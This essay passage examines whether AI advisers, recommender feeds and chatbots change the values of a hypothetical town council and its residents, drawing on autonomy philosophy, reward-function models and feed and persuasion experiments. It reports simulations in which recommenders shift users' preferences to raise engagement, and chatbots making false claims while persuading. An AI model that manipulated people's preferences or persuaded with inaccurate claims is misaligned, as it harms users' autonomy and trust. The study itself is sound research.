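Mele's explanation is that the manipulators bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these capacities as the abilities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Mele adds that Beth did not arrange the bypassing herself and cannot in practice get rid of the resulting values. The town did hire its adviser, but hiring it to draft budgets does not amount to arranging a change in the town's values.

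The dean wanted Beth to change, but nobody wanted the town to stop caring about floods. Some philosophers explain what is wrong in Beth's case by pointing to the manipulator. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* considers cases in which something other than an agent produces the same change. Most explanations that rely on a manipulator do not cover these cases, but explanations based on bypassing do. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that ordinary indoctrination takes away what he calls social autonomy, and that the same idea explains the more fanciful cases. The name suggests that social autonomy concerns relations between people. If so, it fits a case involving a propagandist better than the town's case, in which nobody aimed the feed at flood policy.

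Bypassing is a matter of degree, which makes the council harder to judge than Beth. Suppose the news gave members strong arguments for putting present residents first, and they weighed those arguments and agreed. They reached their new values through their own capacities, even if software chose the arguments. Now suppose the news gave them no arguments to assess but showed them many street parties and hardly ever the river, and their concern for the embankment faded. This is closer to Beth's case, but people who move inland can stop caring about the sea in the same way. If every such change counts as bypassing, people constantly bypass one another's judgement.

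Another of Mele's examples supports a further objection. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years, so she designs an embryo that will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie has an ordinary childhood and reflects on his values as much as anyone does. Diana bypasses none of his capacities, because he has none when she acts. The town's youngest voters, who grew up with AI-curated news, resemble Ernie more than Beth. A test for bypassed capacities is of little use for assessing the values they acquired before they could judge them.

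### Approving of the process

John Christman's test can cover those voters because it does not require that somebody bypassed an earlier self's judgement. Under this test, a value is a person's own if she would not reject it or feel alienated from it after learning how it developed. Approval of this kind is often called reflective endorsement. Christman and Mele both rule out approval given under conditions that prevent reflection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting requirements rather stringent.

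The standard hard case is a woman who knowingly embraces a life of obedience for religious reasons. Some critics think that no autonomous person could choose such a life, so a test of autonomy that she passes must be too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that denying her autonomy would imply that she has no authentic voice in debates about her own faith, and would settle in advance a question that a free society is supposed to discuss. Its *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* grants that the values behind such a life may be deeply problematic even when people embrace them freely, but adds that people in diverse societies also disagree deeply about whether they are.

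The council members would have trouble judging the process that changed their values, because they would judge it using the values it produced. Suppose someone tells a member that her feed showed street events because they held her attention, and that her concern for the embankment faded as a result. She might feel cheated. She might also say that, however she got here, she now sees what a council is for. Her acceptance could mean that the new value is sound, or that she has lost the standard by which she would once have objected.

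People can also reject the process that gave them a value without rejecting the value itself. A man may hate how his father taught him to be brave and still be glad that he is brave. Christman's test is therefore better evidence when people reject both the process and the value.

### Wanting what is on offer

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. He distinguished them from deliberate self-training, as when someone who cannot afford to travel sets out to enjoy her own region. The fox's preference changes without his awareness. One sign of this is that he would want the grapes again if a branch dropped within reach, whereas a fox who had tried them and disliked them would still walk past.

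The council may be like the fox even though it has always had the legal power to fund an embankment. Its members mostly choose from the adviser's drafts. If no draft has included serious flood defence for six years, they may have adjusted their preferences to what the drafts offer rather than to what the council has the power to do.

Voting for the drafts may also have added to the change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people who chose between two things came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later studies found this effect mostly when people's original preferences were weak or uncertain. A new member with no settled view on floods would therefore be more susceptible to this effect than one who had campaigned for the embankment.

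The main objection to Elster is that adapting is often sensible. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has not deceived herself, and it would be insulting to discount her new preference. Donald Bruckner (2009) defended many adaptive preferences on these grounds, and proposed using the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. That brings back the endorsement test and its problem of who is doing the appraising. Elster's comparison still has one advantage over the other tests, because it considers what a person does when the missing option returns as well as what she says about her past.

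### When the one who changes is an institution

A council's values can change even if no member's do. Suppose that all five members start with equal weights on immediate and slow services, so that w, the weight on immediate services, is 1 and they pass an even split. Three then retire, and voters, whose priorities have changed, replace them with people who have always had a w of 1.8. The new majority's best budget is 9.9 for immediate services and 0.1 for flood defence. No member fails Mele's test, because two have kept their values and three acquired theirs in the ordinary way. The voters are the only people here whose judgement might have been bypassed.

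An institution also has something like its own judgement, exercised through hearings, minutes, an opposition and a rule that members give reasons. This can fail even when every member's private judgement works. Suppose each council member thinks hard about the embankment at home, in long conversations with an AI assistant, and they all arrive at the meeting having decided to drop it. They vote without debate. Each may have reflected properly, but the council did not, because no member had to answer a colleague's objection. Conversely, a council with tired and inattentive members may reach a considered decision because its procedures made both sides argue their case openly.

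There is little work on how AI influences group values. Kanwal and Tran note that people's preferences develop together, with indirect effects that can't be understood by studying one person at a time, but they leave the problem to later research. A historical test for institutions would probably have to examine both the voters' histories and the council's procedures, and the two results could differ.

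### A model in which the adviser can change the score

The philosophers' cases involve a single change to a single person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model for repeated interaction. They began with the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system acts, the world moves to a new state and a fixed reward function scores the result. They then let the AI system's actions change the reward function. Their model has five parts:

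M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. T gives the probability of both the next state of the world and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI system's action. For the council, θ could be w, and an action could be a draft budget or a selection of news.

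Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The council's situation is ambiguous because the even split is best at w = 1 and spending everything on immediate services is best at w = 2. Switching from the even split to spending everything on immediate services loses 1.31 by the original values and gains 1.85 by the final ones.

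In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores later exposures at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, converting him yields a net gain from the third step onwards. Most readers think the system has wronged Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the rest, and in that case the influence looks welcome. The reward functions alone may therefore not be enough to determine the right objective. This supports the historical view, because the difference between Bob and the child lies in how each of them changed.

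Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the adviser must choose between two ten-year courses, holding and shifting. If it holds, the budget stays at 5 and 5 and w stays at 1, as it would have without AI. If it shifts, the budget is 10 and 0 every year, and w is 1 in the first year and 2 from then on. An even split scores 4.47 a year whatever w is, so holding always totals 44.7.

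| Objective | Values used to score each year | The adviser's choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the council has that year | Shift (60.1) | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the council ends with | Shift (63.2) | Gives earlier values no say |
| Initial reward | Those the council starts with | Hold (shifting scores 31.6) | Can lock early values in |
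| Natural shifts reward | Those it would have had without the AI system | Hold | Cannot improve on natural change |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, with no departure from natural change allowed | Hold | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Hold | Limits capability and still rewards influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks as correct | Hold if its w is below 1.41, otherwise shift | Somebody has to pick |
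| ParetoUD | Every set the council could come to have | Hold | Often leaves only inaction |

Among existing methods, recommender systems trained on engagement over time come closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a system maximising real-time reward will always influence people if it plans far enough ahead and people would give higher average scores once changed. In the council's example, planning two years ahead is enough.

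Limiting a system to planning one step ahead doesn't solve every problem. Such a system will choose clickbait, because it gets clicks immediately and only later reduces the user's trust. Planning further ahead may prevent this, which is one reason YouTube explored it.

Five of the eight objectives give the cautious answer here, but an objective that does so can also lead the adviser to withhold accurate information. Suppose the council starts at w = 2, and the adviser has an accurate film of a flood in a neighbouring town that would bring members back to w = 1 and an even split. Judged by their starting values, that change would cut each year's score from 6.32 to 4.47, so an adviser that maximised initial reward would withhold the film. If members regained an interest in floods on their own, it could have reason to talk them out of it. Retraining the adviser every year on the council's current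 values might not help, since members who had settled at w = 2 would ask to stay there.

Respecting a person's initial values can even lead the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he succeeds. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant would keep encouraging him.

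They conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and they suspect that no objective is best for every setting. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows how people's values would change, which no designer does. They argue that this strengthens the conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

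### Natural drift and agreement

Under an objective based on natural drift, the missing baseline depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose that, without AI, the town would have reached w = 1.2 after ten years because fewer residents remembered the last flood. The best final budget by those values is 6.9 and 3.1, which scores 4.56. The actual budget of 10 and 0 scores 3.79, so by this objective the AI systems have taken the town much too far. If the town would have reached w = 2 anyway, the objective gives no reason to object.

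But the answer depends on what counts as inaction, because somebody has to draft the budget. The AI system might be compared with the officials who drafted it before, or with cheaper software. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline can be hard to define, and advise more caution when it is. Natural drift is also not always good. If a town's people were slowly becoming crueller to outsiders, the town might be better off if an AI system interrupted that change.

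ParetoUD does not require choosing one set of values. It permits a course of action only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as inaction. It then rules out any permitted course if another is better for some version and worse for none. It also never adds up scores from different versions, which is an advantage because the totals for real-time and final reward treat a point of satisfaction at w = 2 as equal to a point at w = 1, and nobody can check whether it is.

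With 10 units to spend, the even split scores highest by the original values, so no other budget passes. The adviser could still help by finding a saving that left 11 units. A budget of 6 for streets and 5 for flood defence would then score better than the even split by every version. But so would 8.6 for streets and 2.4 for flood defence, which scores 4.48 by the original values and 5.87 by the new ones, compared with 4.47 for the even split. Requiring agreement across all versions therefore keeps the town's score by its original values from falling, but it would let the adviser cut flood defence by about half and make up for it with better streets.

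### Preferences in layers

Kanwal and Tran think the search for influence-free objectives starts from a mistake, because influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. They argue that people work out what they want by acting, using tools and dealing with others. Even asking people what they want affects the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results as survival rates rather than the equivalent death rates. Kanwal and Tran also object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

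They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. An AI system could satisfy one layer at another's expense. For example, a feed could give a user what she wants tonight while weakening her commitment to reading. They propose that designers try to improve people's well-being within five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

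Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, so the council would fail it only while its budget had changed more than its ideals. Reflective endorsement here means that people, looking back from where they end up, approve of the whole course of events. The council passes, but so would Beth, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Epistemic integrity means the system must not make people's factual errors worse, and the council's members are still roughly right about the flood risk.

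Bounded influence is a stricter constraint, which limits both how far people's preferences may depart from a baseline at any time and the total of those departures. If the town would have stayed at w = 1 and the AI systems moved it by 0.1 a year, a limit of 0.2 would have stopped the drift after two years, with a budget of about 6.9 and 3.1. The baseline could be a human tutor in the case of an AI tutor, or a human budget officer in the case of the council, rather than inaction. But the constraint depends only on the size of a change, so a hundred honest public hearings about the embankment could breach it while a small deception might not.

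The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, means that a system unsure of what people want should keep their options open. An adviser that followed it would have kept drafting serious plans for the embankment while the town's view was unsettled. This constraint comes closest to protecting members' judgement, because it keeps the alternative they would need to exercise that judgement in front of them.

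Kanwal and Tran did not test the framework, and they leave open which measures, limits and baseline to use. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline gives the wrong answer where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, so somebody still has to judge which changes are improvements.

### Whether counsel and manipulation can be told apart

The historical view depends on a distinction between engaging people's judgement and bypassing it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the human brain, doubts that anyone can make this distinction in a principled way. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI system's motives, and guesses that there isn't one.

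Byrnes begins with an ordinary idea. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we say that Bob really pressed it, because the causes trace back to his will and not to hers. This treats people's wants as uncaused, but everyone's wants have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and the last conversation they had. The better an AI system could predict a person, the less use it would have for the idea that she acts from a will of her own. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they do not. A system with its own goal might therefore shift a society's norms gradually while classifying each step as helpful advice.

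He then objects to each proposed repair. Penalising any departure from what the person would have wanted without AI would also penalise good advice. Requiring the system to have no stake in what people end up wanting fits our intuitions well, but he thinks nobody can explain a difficult idea without caring whether the listener understands it. Letting the system learn from human judgements about which conversations are acceptable gives no firm protection, because those judgements can drift too.

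In the comments below the essay, Max Harms distinguishes plans from final values. Learning that a shop has closed changes where a person goes, but vivid stories about suffering pigs may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated the claim that plain facts change what people want, though he doubted he could build the distinction into the kind of system he studies. In the council's case, the distinction separates a report on the price of concrete from a stream of touching stories about present residents. But it doesn't determine whether the stories were a legitimate way to change someone's mind, and many people would say that true stories about suffering are exactly what should change it.

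John Wentworth argues that a usable definition of manipulation probably exists. He reasons that a capable mind has to divide problems into smaller ones, and that it could not function if the part working on one problem kept taking over the other parts, so minds must already contain some rule against internal manipulation. He admits that this argument is "frustratingly non-constructive". Byrnes answers that the parts of a mind are not separate enough for the comparison to hold.

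Abram Demski would replace the idea of manipulation with that of legitimacy. He calls a way of changing one's mind legitimate if one would defer in advance to its results. People normally trust their later opinions more than their present ones because they expect to learn, but they make exceptions for opinions they would form when drunk or after being systematically deceived about their own experience. Similarly, they avoid heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it. Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* gives deliberate manipulation by an AI system as an example of an illegitimate way to change someone's mind. He expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values are. Byrnes finds the term helpful but does not regard it as a definition.

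Demski's test avoids the main weakness of Christman's by relying on people whose values have not yet shifted. The question of whether the members of ten years ago would have accepted the change also relies on such people, but in Demski's test they judge the process rather than the reasons for the result. Members might well defer to their later selves if they were told in year one that ten years of public hearings would leave them caring less about floods, but probably not if they were told that ten years of a feed tuned for viewing time would have the same effect.

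Other commenters point to whether people consented to the change, as they do when they hire a coach or a therapist to change them. Consent settles the clear cases, though some clients later feel that their therapist manipulated them. The town consented only to using some software, not to a change in its values.

One commenter proposes testing whether the outcome depends on who is listening, which suits the council better. An adviser with a fixed aim will adjust its arguments until any listener reaches the same conclusion, whereas real counsel would lead different listeners to different conclusions. If the same systems took a hundred towns to 10 and 0, including towns on dangerous rivers and towns that had begun at 2 and 8, the townspeople's own judgement can have had little influence on the result. The test works even if nobody intended the result. It can mislead where there is a right answer,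 since good teachers also bring every pupil to the same sum, but how to divide money between generations is not that kind of question.

Another commenter responds to Byrnes's point about teaching by suggesting that a system could aim for people to understand the arguments fully without aiming for a particular conclusion. An adviser built this way would succeed if members could state the best case for the embankment, whichever way they then voted. Byrnes would presumably reply that beliefs and desires are too entangled for this to work perfectly.

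His scepticism is most convincing for the problem he set himself, restraining a system far more capable than the people it talks to. A definition for that purpose has to withstand a relentless search for loopholes. Courts have no such definition, but they still decide whether a relative pressured a frail man into changing his will, and they can recognise clear cases even though others are borderline. His warning about drifting norms, however, applies to the council. If the town's idea of a fair debate has changed along with its priorities, its people may sincerely certify a process they would once have called rigged.

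### The verdict on the council

The council is in control by Frankfurt's test, since its members are content to have these priorities. Whether it also passes the historical tests depends on facts that the budget does not show. The members did not suffer what Beth did. Nobody hid the river survey from them, and they sometimes sent a draft back, so they were using their judgement at least some of the time.

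If the councillors regularly heard the case for the embankment and reasoned their way to rejecting it, they have changed their minds, and the council has lost no control. If the embankment dropped out of the drafts and the news, and their concern for it faded without their considering it, they lost control of that priority in the broad sense, even if nobody manipulated them. The second account fits better with a council that usually picks from the options the adviser gives it, but the first could be true in a town with a lively opposition.

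The verdict may also differ between people who vote for the same budget. A member who voted for the embankment and gradually stopped supporting it may have lost control of something she valued. A colleague who joined in year eight and had always thought that towns should look after the living has not.

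## Evidence on whether feeds change what people want

Several of the verdicts on the council depend on whether curated news can weaken residents' concern for flood defence without anyone arguing against it. Some researchers studying this question have worked out when a recommender system would gain by changing its users, and others have altered real people's feeds and measured what happened to their views.

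### Why changing users can pay

Most social media platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising (ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media*, 2025), so their algorithms need to show people content that keeps them on the platform. A system can get more clicks by better predicting what a user likes or, if it is rewarded for clicks far enough in the future, by changing her preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

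Suppose a feed shows a resident of the council's town 100 local items a week for two weeks. It can show her a mix of street and river news, or street news only. At the start, she would click on 50 items in a mixed week or 45 in a week of street news. A week of mixed news doesn't change her interests, but a week of street news makes her care more about streets, and she would then click on 65 items in another week of street news.

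| What the feed shows | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total | Total by her starting interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed news both weeks | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Street news both weeks | 45 | 65 | 110 | 90 |

A system rewarded for clicks over both weeks shows her street news, because that loses five clicks in the first week and gains 15 in the second. A system rewarded only for the coming week's clicks shows her mixed news each time, because any later gain from changing what she wants doesn't count toward its reward.

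The short-sighted system can still change her interests by accident. If she had started out clicking on 55 street items, it would have shown her street news from the first week, and her interests would have moved anyway.

### Simulations of the incentive

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers showed in simulations that learning systems would act on this incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a system could acquire the incentive even if it was trained only to do well on the next step. They ran many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to change their surroundings in ways that later raised their scores multiplied. In a simple simulated news service, this selection made users' interests drift faster and further. A/B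 testing for user retention may likewise select for long-term influence without anyone intending it.

The toy service also lost some types of user and ended up serving mostly one type. A platform's audience can therefore change a lot without any individual changing her mind, which is one reason to track individuals rather than audiences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. With partisan users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on. It spent the next quarter showing them articles from the opposing side. They rarely clicked on these articles, but the exposure hardened their views. The recommender then switched to articles from their own side and got more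 clicks than it could have before their views hardened. It did not do this to the centrist user.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that planned ahead with a short-sighted one. The planner earned more engagement (7.49 against 5.71 on the paper's scale), but its choices scored lower when judged by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). Both systems pushed users towards the same region of preferences, but the planner pushed much harder. A version of the planner that was penalized for shifting users' preferences scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by their initial preferences.

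All three simulations assume that feeds can change people's preferences. In Krueger and colleagues' model, seeing an article on a topic always raises interest in that topic. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the hardening effect into their simulated users, based on some evidence from real platforms. Carroll and colleagues assumed that people drift towards whatever preferences are convenient, and chose a setting in which a planner would exploit this. They also used "preference" for whatever drives a person's choice at one moment, and acknowledged that this does not capture long-term preferences. The simulations are good evidence about what a system would do if users' preferences could be changed, but they can't show how changeable real users' preferences are.

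It is also uncertain how many real feeds plan ahead. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described the pursuit of long-term engagement as a growing trend. But according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), Twitter (now X) ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one. That is closer to the short-sighted system, so any effect such a feed has on its users may be accidental.

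### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known field experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with the platforms' owner, Meta. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, describes another experiment in the project, which cut the number of reshared posts and also left attitudes unchanged.

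Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers polarize users. For three months from 24 September 2020, they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down some users' feeds. These posts then made up 36.2 per cent of what those users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Across 23,377 participants, the change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

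The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see, which suggests they still wanted to see them.

The project's terms gave Meta little room to influence these results. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and could not censor findings.

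The later dispute concerned the control group. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a letter that five social scientists published in *Science* in September 2024. They objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for emergency changes that Meta made to Facebook's algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The critics showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced the misinformation the control group saw. So for part of the study, the chronological feed was compared with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

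The critics' evidence is about exposure to misinformation, so it does not show that the ordinary algorithm changes attitudes, but it makes the null result harder to apply to ordinary times. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment ran through the same months, so its participants presumably used the altered algorithm too.

In the YouTube experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched five videos, choosing from recommendations that the researchers had adjusted. The adjustments changed what people watched and for how long, but their political attitudes again barely changed. The researchers emphasise that they did not test long-term exposure or people who might be especially susceptible.

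### What people click on and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for a study that did not try to change them. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest from accounts that user followed, then asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it. The algorithm picked more tweets that were emotional or hostile to the other political side, and users said its selection made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

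This result counts against the idea that the feed had already changed its users' wants to match what it showed them. If it had, we would expect them to say they wanted those posts. Instead, they still had a standard for judging its selection of political posts, and they found it no better than a plain list of recent posts. They resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict more than the contented council members.

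Milli and colleagues also found that a feed following users' stated wishes would have contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with what users already thought. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a newer paper that also found a conflict between engagement and users' values on X.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether this kind of content changes how people feel. They used software that didn't need X's cooperation to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days. For some users, they moved up posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and for others they moved these posts down.

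Northeastern University reports that users who saw less of this content became about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more became about two points cooler. The researchers reranked posts without removing any, and one of them said participants could not notice. The effect is small, but the experiment is good evidence that the order of posts alone can change a political feeling within days.

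Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a newer trial in which participants had a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. A feed can therefore hold people's interest while showing them less hostility, so the engagement incentive seems less of a trap than the simulations suggest.

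### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments removed or weakened an algorithm for people who had already been using it. If the algorithm had changed these people years earlier, three months without it might not change them back, and the experiment would show no effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by also studying people who had not been using the algorithm.

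In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. That summer, researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the effects of switching feeds, in standard deviations. For the attitude measures, positive numbers indicate a shift toward conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

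| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | −0.004 | 0.002 |

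Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, except on partisanship. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects, even though the group that started with it on was about three times as large as the group that started with it off.

The study therefore supports the claim that switching the algorithm on shifted opinions and switching it off did not shift them back, but the two effects were measured in different people. Those who switched it off were already using the algorithmic feed when they joined the study, and nobody had measured their views before they started using it. No participant was assigned to the algorithm for seven weeks and then taken off it. The two groups also differed in age, education and how they used X. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a wish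 for control, could explain part of the asymmetry.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed users about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. Among users new to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts and see their posts.

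If this explanation is right, her opinion may persist more because of the list of accounts she follows than because she has changed. It might fade if she cleared the list, or she might have come to believe what the activists said and keep believing it without their posts. Gauthier and colleagues did not test what happens when people clear the list, although doing so would go a long way towards distinguishing a lasting change from one that depends on a steady supply of posts.

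The result also does not show that the algorithm changed people's views because doing so made them easier to engage. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed did engage more, but it also showed them more popular posts, which could explain the increase. Their views became more conservative because the algorithm promoted conservative content, and the change seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and Independents, who were already more open to it. A feed with a different slant might influence different people or have no effect.

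The X and Facebook findings conflict less than they appear to in headlines. In the Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, and the effects on X were about that size or smaller. Both experiments found no change in how much people disliked the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did change that feeling, but they did it by deliberately selecting hostile posts.

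### How far the results reach

These experiments measured feelings towards political parties, opinions on current events, and policy priorities. Only the priorities come close to values. But the Republican priorities in the X study included inflation, immigration and crime, and people may rank inflation higher simply because they have read more about it. The materialism survey that Schwartz describes had a similar weakness. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. This is plausible, but we would see the same null result on partisanship if feeds never changed such identities.

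The longest of these trials lasted about three months, whereas the council's priorities took ten years to change. Suppose a feed shifted residents' concern for future floods by 0.05 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment could not have ruled out an effect that small. If the shifts added up for ten years, they would total 2 standard deviations, and the typical resident would then hold a view that only about one in 40 held at the start. But people could instead adjust to the feed in the first few weeks and then stop changing. The total after ten years would then still be 0.05 standard deviations, which is equally consistent with the experiments.

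Nearly all of these trials also compare individuals within one society, so they can't detect effects that reach everyone in it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feed shifts each user by 0.05 through what she sees herself and by another 0.30 through what it does to local reporters, candidates and neighbours. Someone who leaves the feed still reads those reporters and talks to those neighbours, so an experiment would compare a shift of 0.35 with one of 0.30 and measure an effect of 0.05. The indirect effect could also be zero or run the other way. To detect it, researchers would need to change the feed for some whole towns and leave others alone, or compare places that adopted a platform at different times.

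This gap matters a great deal for the council because residents learn largely from one another what duties their town has. The trials make it hard to believe that a few weeks of a curated feed could stop a typical resident from caring about floods, but they do show that ranking can shift opinions a little without users noticing. No experiment described here was designed to test whether such shifts could accumulate over years and across a whole community until the town no longer wants its embankment.

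## Evidence on whether chatbots and writing assistants change what people believe and value

A chatbot can write an argument for one person and then answer her objections, whereas a feed only chooses among existing items, so we might expect a chatbot to change minds faster. Researchers have tested this with tens of thousands of people, mostly by measuring opinions on single issues. For a chatbot to have caused what happened to the council, it would have to change how much people care about the future, which is harder to measure.

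### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant to adopt a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across the set-ups tested, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, compared with the final ratings of people who had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

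In these trials, giving the models personal information about participants, such as their age and politics, made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Persuasion also increased when a second model predicted how far each possible reply would move the listener and picked the best of at least 12. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, so that it at least matched an older version of GPT-4o. A firm that sells budget advisers to towns could afford to do the same.

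The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

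Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

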